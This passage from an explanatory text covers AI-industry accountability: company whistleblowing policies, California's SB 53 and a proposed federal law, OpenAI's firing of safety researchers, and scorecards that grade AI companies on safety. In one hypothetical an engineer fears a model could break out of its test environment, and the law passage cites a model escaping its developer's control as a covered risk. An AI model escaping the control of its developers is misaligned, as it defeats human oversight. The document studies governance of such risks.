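The evidence on the first demand comes mostly from the companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, OpenAI said it had non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Anthropic said its agreements contained nothing that could deter staff from disclosing risks. Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure, which the signers wanted to allow. Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not answer, according to Fortune (2025). Meta has used an arbitration clause to stop a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company.

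Companies have done more about anonymous reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they have technical measures to hide the identity of anyone who files a report. xAI allows anonymous reports but told the institute that its policy specifies no such measures. No independent expert body receives reports in the way the signers proposed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblowing charity, offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets employees anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information.

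Companies have hardly changed their position on employees going public. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff are always free to report to outside authorities, but it lists only public bodies such as regulators, the police and Congress. It counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. The policy promises American staff no protection for going public, but an appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect people who do so in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

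The institute asked OpenAI whether its policy protected people who disclosed concerns to outsiders, such as journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the answer "Full", but its attached note mentioned only government agencies. Readers could spot this overstatement because OpenAI had published the policy, and AIWI wanted every other company to publish its own.

### Publish Your Policies

AIWI launched its campaign in Washington on 30 July 2025. OpenAI was then the only frontier company with a public policy, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaign's page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, describes two levels of transparency:

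- **Level 1:** the company publishes its whole policy, including whom it protects, what they can report, who investigates and how long this takes.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and how many whistleblowers later left.

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. A company that only says it has a policy and gives a contact address doesn't qualify.

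More than 30 organisations and experts backed the call. The supporters listed in AIWI's launch announcement, *AI Companies*, include established whistleblowing groups such as Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project, along with the Future of Life Institute, Encode, The Midas Project, SaferAI, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. This coalition is broader than AI safety groups usually manage, probably because the request is modest and has little to do with whether people expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

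AIWI had interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share didn't know about their company's whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. Others distrusted it. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on how to report.

Level 2 is less ambitious than it sounds. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics about whistleblowing cases. It also cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American firms, which found that firms with more reports tended to receive fewer and smaller government fines. This is a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign, though it doesn't prove that reporting reduces fines, because better-run firms may encourage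 more reports.

AIWI notes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, and a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about. The figure shows that internal reporters face real danger, but it doesn't show that they would have been safe if they had gone straight to a regulator.

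One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. AIWI's co-founder Karl Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. AI companies have accepted much harsher criticism of their safety frameworks without involving lawyers.

#### Anthropic's partial policy

In December 2025 Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Some research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be allowed to use the channel.

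Anthropic promised to monitor how well the policy works and to have it reviewed internally and externally. AIWI said Anthropic was the first frontier company to make such a commitment, though the company had not agreed to publish the results, which Level 2 would require it to do.

The usefulness of a channel for reporting broken promises depends on what the company has promised. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. If it now trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, an employee might have no broken rule to report.

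#### OpenAI's revised policy

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. AIWI had reviewed the old version and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier company. OpenAI's compliance team now coordinates reports. The legal team controlled the old system, and AIWI had objected to this because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company.

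The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, including breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, unsafe behaviour by a model and gaps in testing. But it treats these concerns less formally than misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns, which it reviews to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. It says this review is not a formal investigation.

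This is understandable, since researchers often disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and an investigator can't settle that question by finding a culprit. It would also have done little for the two employees who warned about monitoring, because they had already reached top executives, who had made a decision.

### Who publishes now

By AIWI's count in January 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies, and Anthropic's was incomplete. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found fragments of policies at Google DeepMind and Meta the previous July.

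| Company | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, first published in October 2024 and revised in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's general code of conduct |
| Meta | Code of conduct, full harassment policy and details of a reporting line |
| xAI | Confirmation that a policy exists |
| Mistral | Confirmation that a policy exists |

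Google disputes its place on this list. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has a public policy, pointing to its code of conduct, and also mentioned several internal policies. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of progress. AIWI's stricter standard is more useful, because an employee deciding whether to report a dangerous model needs to know who will investigate and what happens if a manager retaliates.

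However, AIWI goes too far when it argues that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. Google told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and reaches an outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. OpenAI reported no specific deadlines at the time. But a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems, which AIWI cites, put Google in the bottom three. Publishing the policies would help settle whether Google's system is stronger than OpenAI's.

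### Campaign, scandal or law?

OpenAI published its first policy nine months before the campaign began, so the campaign can't have caused it. The disputes over exit agreements and confidentiality are a much better explanation, and the Right to Warn letter added to the pressure.

Anthropic's policy is the campaign's best claim to success. It appeared less than five months after the launch, and AIWI says Anthropic acted without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. There was some pressure from regulation, though, because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel. The law doesn't require them to publish a whistleblowing policy, so something else must have persuaded Anthropic to do so. AIWI's campaign probably helped, as did the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which Anthropic had already said that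 it expected to share more soon.

The law had more influence on OpenAI's 2026 revision. The new policy cites SB 53 and links to the state attorney general's whistleblower page. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the group's recommendations. The new policy overlaps with eight of them, but perhaps only because OpenAI and AIWI had read the same international standards. Competition may also have played a part, since The Information reported the new policy as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic.

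The other four companies on AIWI's list had not published full policies by January 2026, six months into the campaign.

### What the law would do for a worried engineer

Suppose an engineer in California believes that a new model could break out of its test environment, but the managers disagree and carry on testing. SB 53 gives the engineer two ways to warn the authorities. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains both in detail.

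The first is to report a catastrophic risk. The engineer must work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", and must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. The danger must also involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model escaping its developer's control as one of the causes, so the engineer's concern is of the right kind. But nobody can calculate how many people an escaped model would hurt, and a break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably fall far short of the threshold.

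The second way is to report a breach of the law, which any employee can do. Large frontier developers must now follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to monitor models during testing and doesn't do it, an engineer can report this without having to predict that anyone will die. This could be the more useful protection, but it depends on the company having promised something specific.

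The engineer can take either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to the press.

#### What critics say about SB 53

Earlier drafts also protected contractors, board members and employees in any role. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protections for most of these people and raised the threshold for harm. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, and an expert panel convened by California's governor had recommended protecting them three months before the amendments.

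The law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk before harm occurs, and any employee who reports that a company is ignoring its framework. The newspaper therefore overstates its case when it says the law doesn't protect people who report a danger in advance. But its comparison with other industries is a strong criticism of the law. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard, whether or not it could kill 50 people.

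The penalties are weak too. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, while the law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawsuits may deter companies more. If an employee sues, the company may have to prove that it had other reasons for its decision. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages, but according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and will lead to expensive litigation over what an employee can get. SB 53 also has no provision on taking away equity, which OpenAI had threatened to do.

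#### The proposed federal standard

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. An employee would need a reasonable belief that the danger existed, but wouldn't have to estimate deaths or damage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same wording has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required them to foresee a catastrophe.

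New York already has a similar standard in its general employment law, which can cover significant harm to even one person:

| | California's SB 53 | New York law | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger the engineer can report** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same as New York, plus danger to national security |
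| **Whom it covers** | Employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| **Status** | In force | In force | Not yet law |

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's website, where they can remain anonymous, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

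The federal proposal has moved slowly. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December the bill was still unfinished, and the House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had blanks for its bill number and committee. The amendment does not protect anyone yet, and it may not survive into the final law. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of the protections.

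### The argument over trade secrets

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because an employee who leaves with details of how a company trains its models could seriously harm it, and might claim to be a whistleblower to avoid the consequences.

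Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, accepted part of this argument. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high". Encode had also joined AIWI's coalition. It is odd to press companies to publish their whistleblowing policies while defending a law that leaves out most of the people who might need them. But the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and Encode may have thought another would fail.

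AIWI replies that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. This fully answers the objection to publishing a policy, but not the objection to protecting disclosures, which can contain secrets.

The law can protect people who report to a regulator without letting them disclose the same information publicly. The California Legislature exempted whistleblower reports under SB 53 from the state's public records law, so a competitor can't get a copy through a records request. The Right to Warn signers also accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and should use a confidential process first if an adequate one existed. Leaks are still possible, but these safeguards make it harder to defend SB 53's narrow definition of a whistleblower as a way to prevent them. A contractor who writes to the attorney general is no more likely to reveal a secret than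 an employee who does the same.

### The firings at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a "breach of trust". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and the company denied this.

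Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable to humans, and says OpenAI complained that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and reported it within minutes. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

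Koch runs AIWI and wrote the article with two other critics of the company, so it is not neutral. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. An earlier case was just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

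OpenAI's policy doesn't resolve such disputes, because it forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith but also treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. When an employee discusses a safety problem with an outside evaluator, either rule could apply, and OpenAI's own investigators decide which one does. An independent body like the one the Right to Warn signers asked for could have looked at the evidence in confidence.

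## Public scorecards: grading companies on safety

A group that publishes a scorecard grades companies against a fixed list of criteria. It can't inspect or punish a company, and it relies mostly on what the company has made public. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the best-known scorecard, wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" to offset the commercial pressure to cut corners. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the institute is trying to make skipping a safeguard less rewarding.

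Four scorecards published since the start of 2025 cover most of the norms in the previous chapters. Their results can look contradictory, as when OpenAI got 83 per cent on one and 33 per cent on another in the same year.

### Turning a promise into a question

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. In one commitment, the companies promised to work on "empowering trust and safety teams". Nobody can check whether a company has kept this promise as worded, because even a company with too few moderators could claim to have empowered them.

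Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, rewrote the eight commitments as 30 questions with yes-or-no answers. They handled the promise about safety teams like this:

1. They separated it from the rest of its commitment, which also covered research, privacy and protecting children.
2. They decided what would count as a yes. The company had to name such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
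3. They searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence.
4. Two of them scored the company separately, each supplying a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreement.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point on this question, because both had made safety checks part of launching a model and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI did not, though it came first overall.

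A promise can be checked only once someone defines what counts as keeping it. Wang and colleagues had to write that definition themselves because the White House hadn't, so a company that scores badly can say that it kept its promise as it understood it. The researchers sensibly conclude that governments should specify what evidence would show that a company has kept a commitment.

The 16 companies scored an average of 52 per cent, according to the published summary by Wang and colleagues, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

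Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three criteria for this commitment, Google and Amazon met one, and the other 11 companies met none. (One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but these results work out at 17.) Some secrecy is reasonable here, but each criterion was met by at least one company, so some useful disclosure is possible.

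The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies were already doing rather than changes they made because of the commitments.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul in May 2024 had until February 2025 to deliver them, and this deadline makes their promise much easier to check. Days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025) graded all 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

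The tracker also covered the quality of the frameworks, and the Midas Project found that even companies that had published one, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, described their risk thresholds vaguely. A single letter grade can't show whether a company failed to publish a framework as promised or published a weak one, so readers have to check the details. The tracker was still effective for a group with one full-time employee. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

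### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI studied the wording of the frameworks in much greater depth. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks.

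A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it covers the subject moderately well and 100 if it could hardly be better. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it has only said it may consider.

The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. No company reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and none got more than 10 per cent for looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. More than half the frameworks don't mention an executive in charge of risk, a common role in banks.

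Marks such as 34 per cent look worse than they are because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. Stelling and colleagues therefore added a fairer comparison by calculating the score a company would get if it adopted the practices of the top-scoring company on each criterion.

Such a company would, for example, copy Anthropic's description of its risk officer, which scored 75 per cent, and Meta's analysis of how a disaster might unfold, which scored 41. It would get 47 per cent for identifying risks, 39 for analysing them, 54 for treating them and 75 for governance. The four parts count equally, so its total would be (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4, or about 54 per cent, which is three times the median.

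This is the most useful number in the study because a company can hardly call a commitment impossible when a rival has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 per cent. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, though executives would have to give up some control.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four scorecards. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Encode's Sneha Revanur, then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about.

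The institute has published four editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
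| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The rise between the first two editions is hard to interpret because the Future of Life Institute changed its set of indicators, using 42 in 2024 and 33 the following July. The last two editions are much easier to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved.

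Small changes in scores still mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 points. If all seven reviewers graded it in all six domains, lowering four of the 42 grades by one step, such as from B to B-, would produce a drop of that size. Two reviewers had also left the panel since December, and one had joined. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

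DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, though the company never published a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the December 2025 reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for things that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents. Reviewers have to judge how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law, and the panel's judgment may have changed.

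#### How Anthropic got its C+

The index uses the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, with an extra 0.3 for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus. In July 2026 Anthropic got these grades:

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
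| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |

The values average 2.55, but the institute reports 2.66 because it averages the six domain scores before rounding them to letters. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, which rarely matches a letter exactly. For example, if four reviewers give a company a B- and three give it a B, the domain score is (4 × 2.7 + 3 × 3.0) ÷ 7, or 2.83, which the institute would print as a B-. It seems to round down every time, since it gave OpenAI's 2.28 a C when a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic's domain scores must have been about 0.11 higher, on average, than its letters suggest.

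Averaging also hides the grade that matters most to the institute, existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the highest grade, a D+, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". But the domain counts for only a sixth of the total, so a zero in it would have lowered Anthropic's overall score to about 2.4, which is still a C+.

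Few people would accept a safety grade for an airline that let good customer information make up for bad maintenance. The institute could set a minimum score for existential safety and fail any company that missed it. But all nine companies might then fail, and the index would no longer give a company much reason to do better than its rivals.

#### The weakened promises to pause

The main finding of the July 2026 edition is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The reviewers objected most to escape clauses that depend on what competitors do, since each company can then use another's behavior as an excuse. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

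Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B-, because the reviewers found the framework the most detailed of the nine and liked its provisions for outside review. A domain grade combines so many things that it can rise despite a change the reviewers deplored. A reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that the framework had improved in the same half-year that Anthropic removed its best-known promise.

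Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. They recommend comparing successive versions of a framework, which is harder when a company doesn't publish a list of changes. They scored Anthropic on the version of its framework that still contained the promise to pause.

### Why the results differ

The three larger scorecards give quite different pictures of the same companies:

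| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's study of frameworks | Study of the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 83% |
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 80% |
| Google | C | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 67% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43% |
| xAI | F | 16% | Did not sign |

SaferAI grades the wording of a company's commitments in one document and ignores everything else the company has published. This is why Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although the AI Safety Index puts it well behind. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe might happen, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google publishes more safety research, but that doesn't count towards its SaferAI grade.

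Wang and colleagues grade companies on disclosure. A company gets a point if its own publications show that it did what it promised, and for many questions modest evidence is enough. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Under this lenient standard, a large company that publishes a lot can score 70 or 80 per cent.

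The AI Safety Index also covers conduct, such as how models perform in outside tests and whether products have hurt people. The difference from SaferAI's ratings is clearest for xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI still credits xAI for the promise and scores it close to the median. In the index, xAI gets an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children.

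The scorecards cover different periods too. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, and the index stopped in June 2026, before most of that year's slowdowns. The percentages and letter grades can't be converted into each other, so the order of the companies is more informative than their scores. But the companies at the top are too close to rank. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question out of 30 in the White House study and lost to it by one percentage point in SaferAI's.

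The four scorecards are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. The Future of Life Institute assesses safety frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, and says SaferAI did that whole part of the analysis in July 2025. AIWI helped with the institute's research on whistleblowing, and the Center for AI Safety provides some of the institute's model tests. When SaferAI and the institute both conclude that frameworks are weak, their conclusions therefore rest partly on the same work.

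### Counting silence as failure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in the White House study can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything.

A few zeros are plainly unfair. Some of the 16 companies got no points for protecting model weights, though they mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. In contrast, companies that don't produce AI-made pictures or sound got all four points for the commitment to watermark them, which raised their scores by 13 percentage points. It would have been better to treat both questions as "not applicable" for these companies.

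Still, graders have good reason to count silence against a company. If they ignored unexplained gaps, the most secretive companies would score best, and a company that has kept a promise can usually prove it easily. The argument is weakest for security and weapons tests, where publishing details can itself be dangerous. For everything else, a zero is reasonable as long as readers understand that it means "no public evidence".

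The index's reviewers disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which publish almost nothing about how staff can report problems. Some reviewers found nothing to grade. Others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation at these companies, though employees with no safe way to complain might not report it. The institute also has to assume that what companies tell it is true, which it calls a significant limitation.

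### The reviewers' discretion

Every scorecard depends on somebody's judgement. Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 answers (75.6 per cent), which they call substantial agreement. But roughly half the answers were yes and half were no, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. To their credit, Wang and colleagues published the evidence for every answer, so a company can challenge any of them.

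Stelling and colleagues did the same, with more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions for improvement. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. G42 may have done well because SaferAI gave it good advice, but it also had help from the people who wrote the grading criteria.

The AI Safety Index gives its reviewers the most freedom. They can weigh the indicators within a domain as they like, so a reviewer can decide that a serious incident outweighs three good policies, which a fixed formula can't do. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre or that half thought it good and half bad. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

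The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it has closer ties to some of them than to the companies. Revanur has served on all four panels, and the institute helps fund Encode, which she runs. Russell has signed the institute's open letters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. People who study a danger for a living often worry about it, so this doesn't discredit the grades, but a panel with one or two well-informed sceptics would be worth trying.

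Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still had no safety framework, which it had promised in Seoul. Meta had also released its models' weights and had written a framework.

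### Credit for agreeing with the publisher

Two of the ten indicators on information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it has endorsed the statement the institute published in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Rewarding companies for answering the survey is easier to defend, because a company that answers questions is being more open. Companies have used the survey to disclose things they hadn't told anybody else, including how their whistleblowing systems work. But they get credit twice, once for answering and again when their answers serve as evidence for other indicators. It would be cleaner to reward only what the company discloses.

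Giving companies credit for signing the statement is a mistake, because supporting their grader's campaign isn't a measure of how open they are. A careful company could reasonably believe that a prohibition would be unworkable or would help reckless developers, and a careless one could sign to improve its image. The institute also added the indicator in a hurry. It published the statement on 22 October 2025 and stopped collecting evidence for the next edition 17 days later.

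The indicator probably has little effect on the grades. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That is too little to give a failing company a passing grade, but it is more than twice the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+. Reviewers can also ignore the indicator. It does more damage to the index's reputation, because a company with a bad grade can now say that it failed a test of loyalty.

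### Do grades change what companies do?

In July 2025 the institute listed things that each company could do to improve its grade "with relatively modest effort". A year later the results were mixed:

| Company | What the institute asked for in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Published part of it |
| Google DeepMind | The same | Shared details in the survey |
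| Meta | The same | Shared some details, but no full policy |
| xAI | Strengthen its draft safety framework | Published a final version |
| Z.ai | Publish the framework it promised in Seoul | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Publish a framework | Not published |
| All | Publish a first plan for controlling human-level AI | No plan that reviewers found credible |

Even the successes are doubtful. AIWI was campaigning for whistleblowing policies at the same time, and California was passing a law on the subject. The institute praised xAI's final framework for including numerical thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company had removed specific thresholds from the draft. They add that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking.

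Praise from the institute did not always keep a practice going. In July 2025 it commended Anthropic for not training its models on users' data and for running the only trials of whether AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. By December, Anthropic had begun training on users' conversations by default, and its latest round of risk tests included no such trial. In July 2026 the institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on its flagship model. Anthropic had found these trials slow and ambiguous, so it may have had good reasons to stop.

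The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that at first hardly any of them had been interested in taking part. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, including Meta, which the institute had urged to do so the previous December. But five of eight had answered in December, and xAI has since stopped. Answering a survey also takes much less effort than changing how a company tests its models.

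SaferAI can point to a larger change. Meta's score rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Between those ratings, Meta published its first framework, which it had promised in Seoul before SaferAI graded any company. That promise is a more likely reason for the framework than SaferAI's grade.

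#### Evidence from environmental ratings

Researchers have studied ratings in other industries for much longer. KLD Research & Analytics, a pioneer in socially responsible investing, rated American companies on their environmental records so that investors could avoid those with poor records. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially those that could improve cheaply or had a lot to gain.

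The study looked at what happened when KLD began rating more companies, which avoids some of the bias in comparing companies that differ in other ways. An early version covered nearly 600 companies. Those with poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than the others, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch website on sustainable business.

If AI companies behave in the same way, the worst ones should improve most, and they should start with the easiest changes. The index results fit the second prediction fairly well, since companies filled in surveys and published documents but didn't produce plans for controlling superhuman AI. The results only partly fit the first prediction. Meta has improved in every edition since its F in 2024, but DeepSeek is failing again and xAI got its first F in July 2026.

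A good rating can discourage the behaviour it rewards. BYU Marriott (2022), an American business school, described a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, when corporate philanthropy was more controversial. Companies cut their charitable giving by about 25 per cent immediately after the ratings firm KLD gave them high marks for it. The researchers' explanation is that a company may not welcome praise for something its society doesn't value. AI companies could face a similar problem with customers who dislike caution. One of the index's reviewers credited Anthropic for its limits on surveillance, and the Pentagon dropped the company over limits of that kind.

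Ratings also need to measure things that predict harm. KLD listed both "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more regulations, while the strengths didn't accurately predict either. AI scorecards mostly list strengths, such as a published framework, a whistleblowing policy or a programme that pays people to find flaws. The two indicators the institute added in 2026, on incidents and military use, are closer to KLD's concerns. They may better predict which companies will cause harm, though nobody has tested this for AI.

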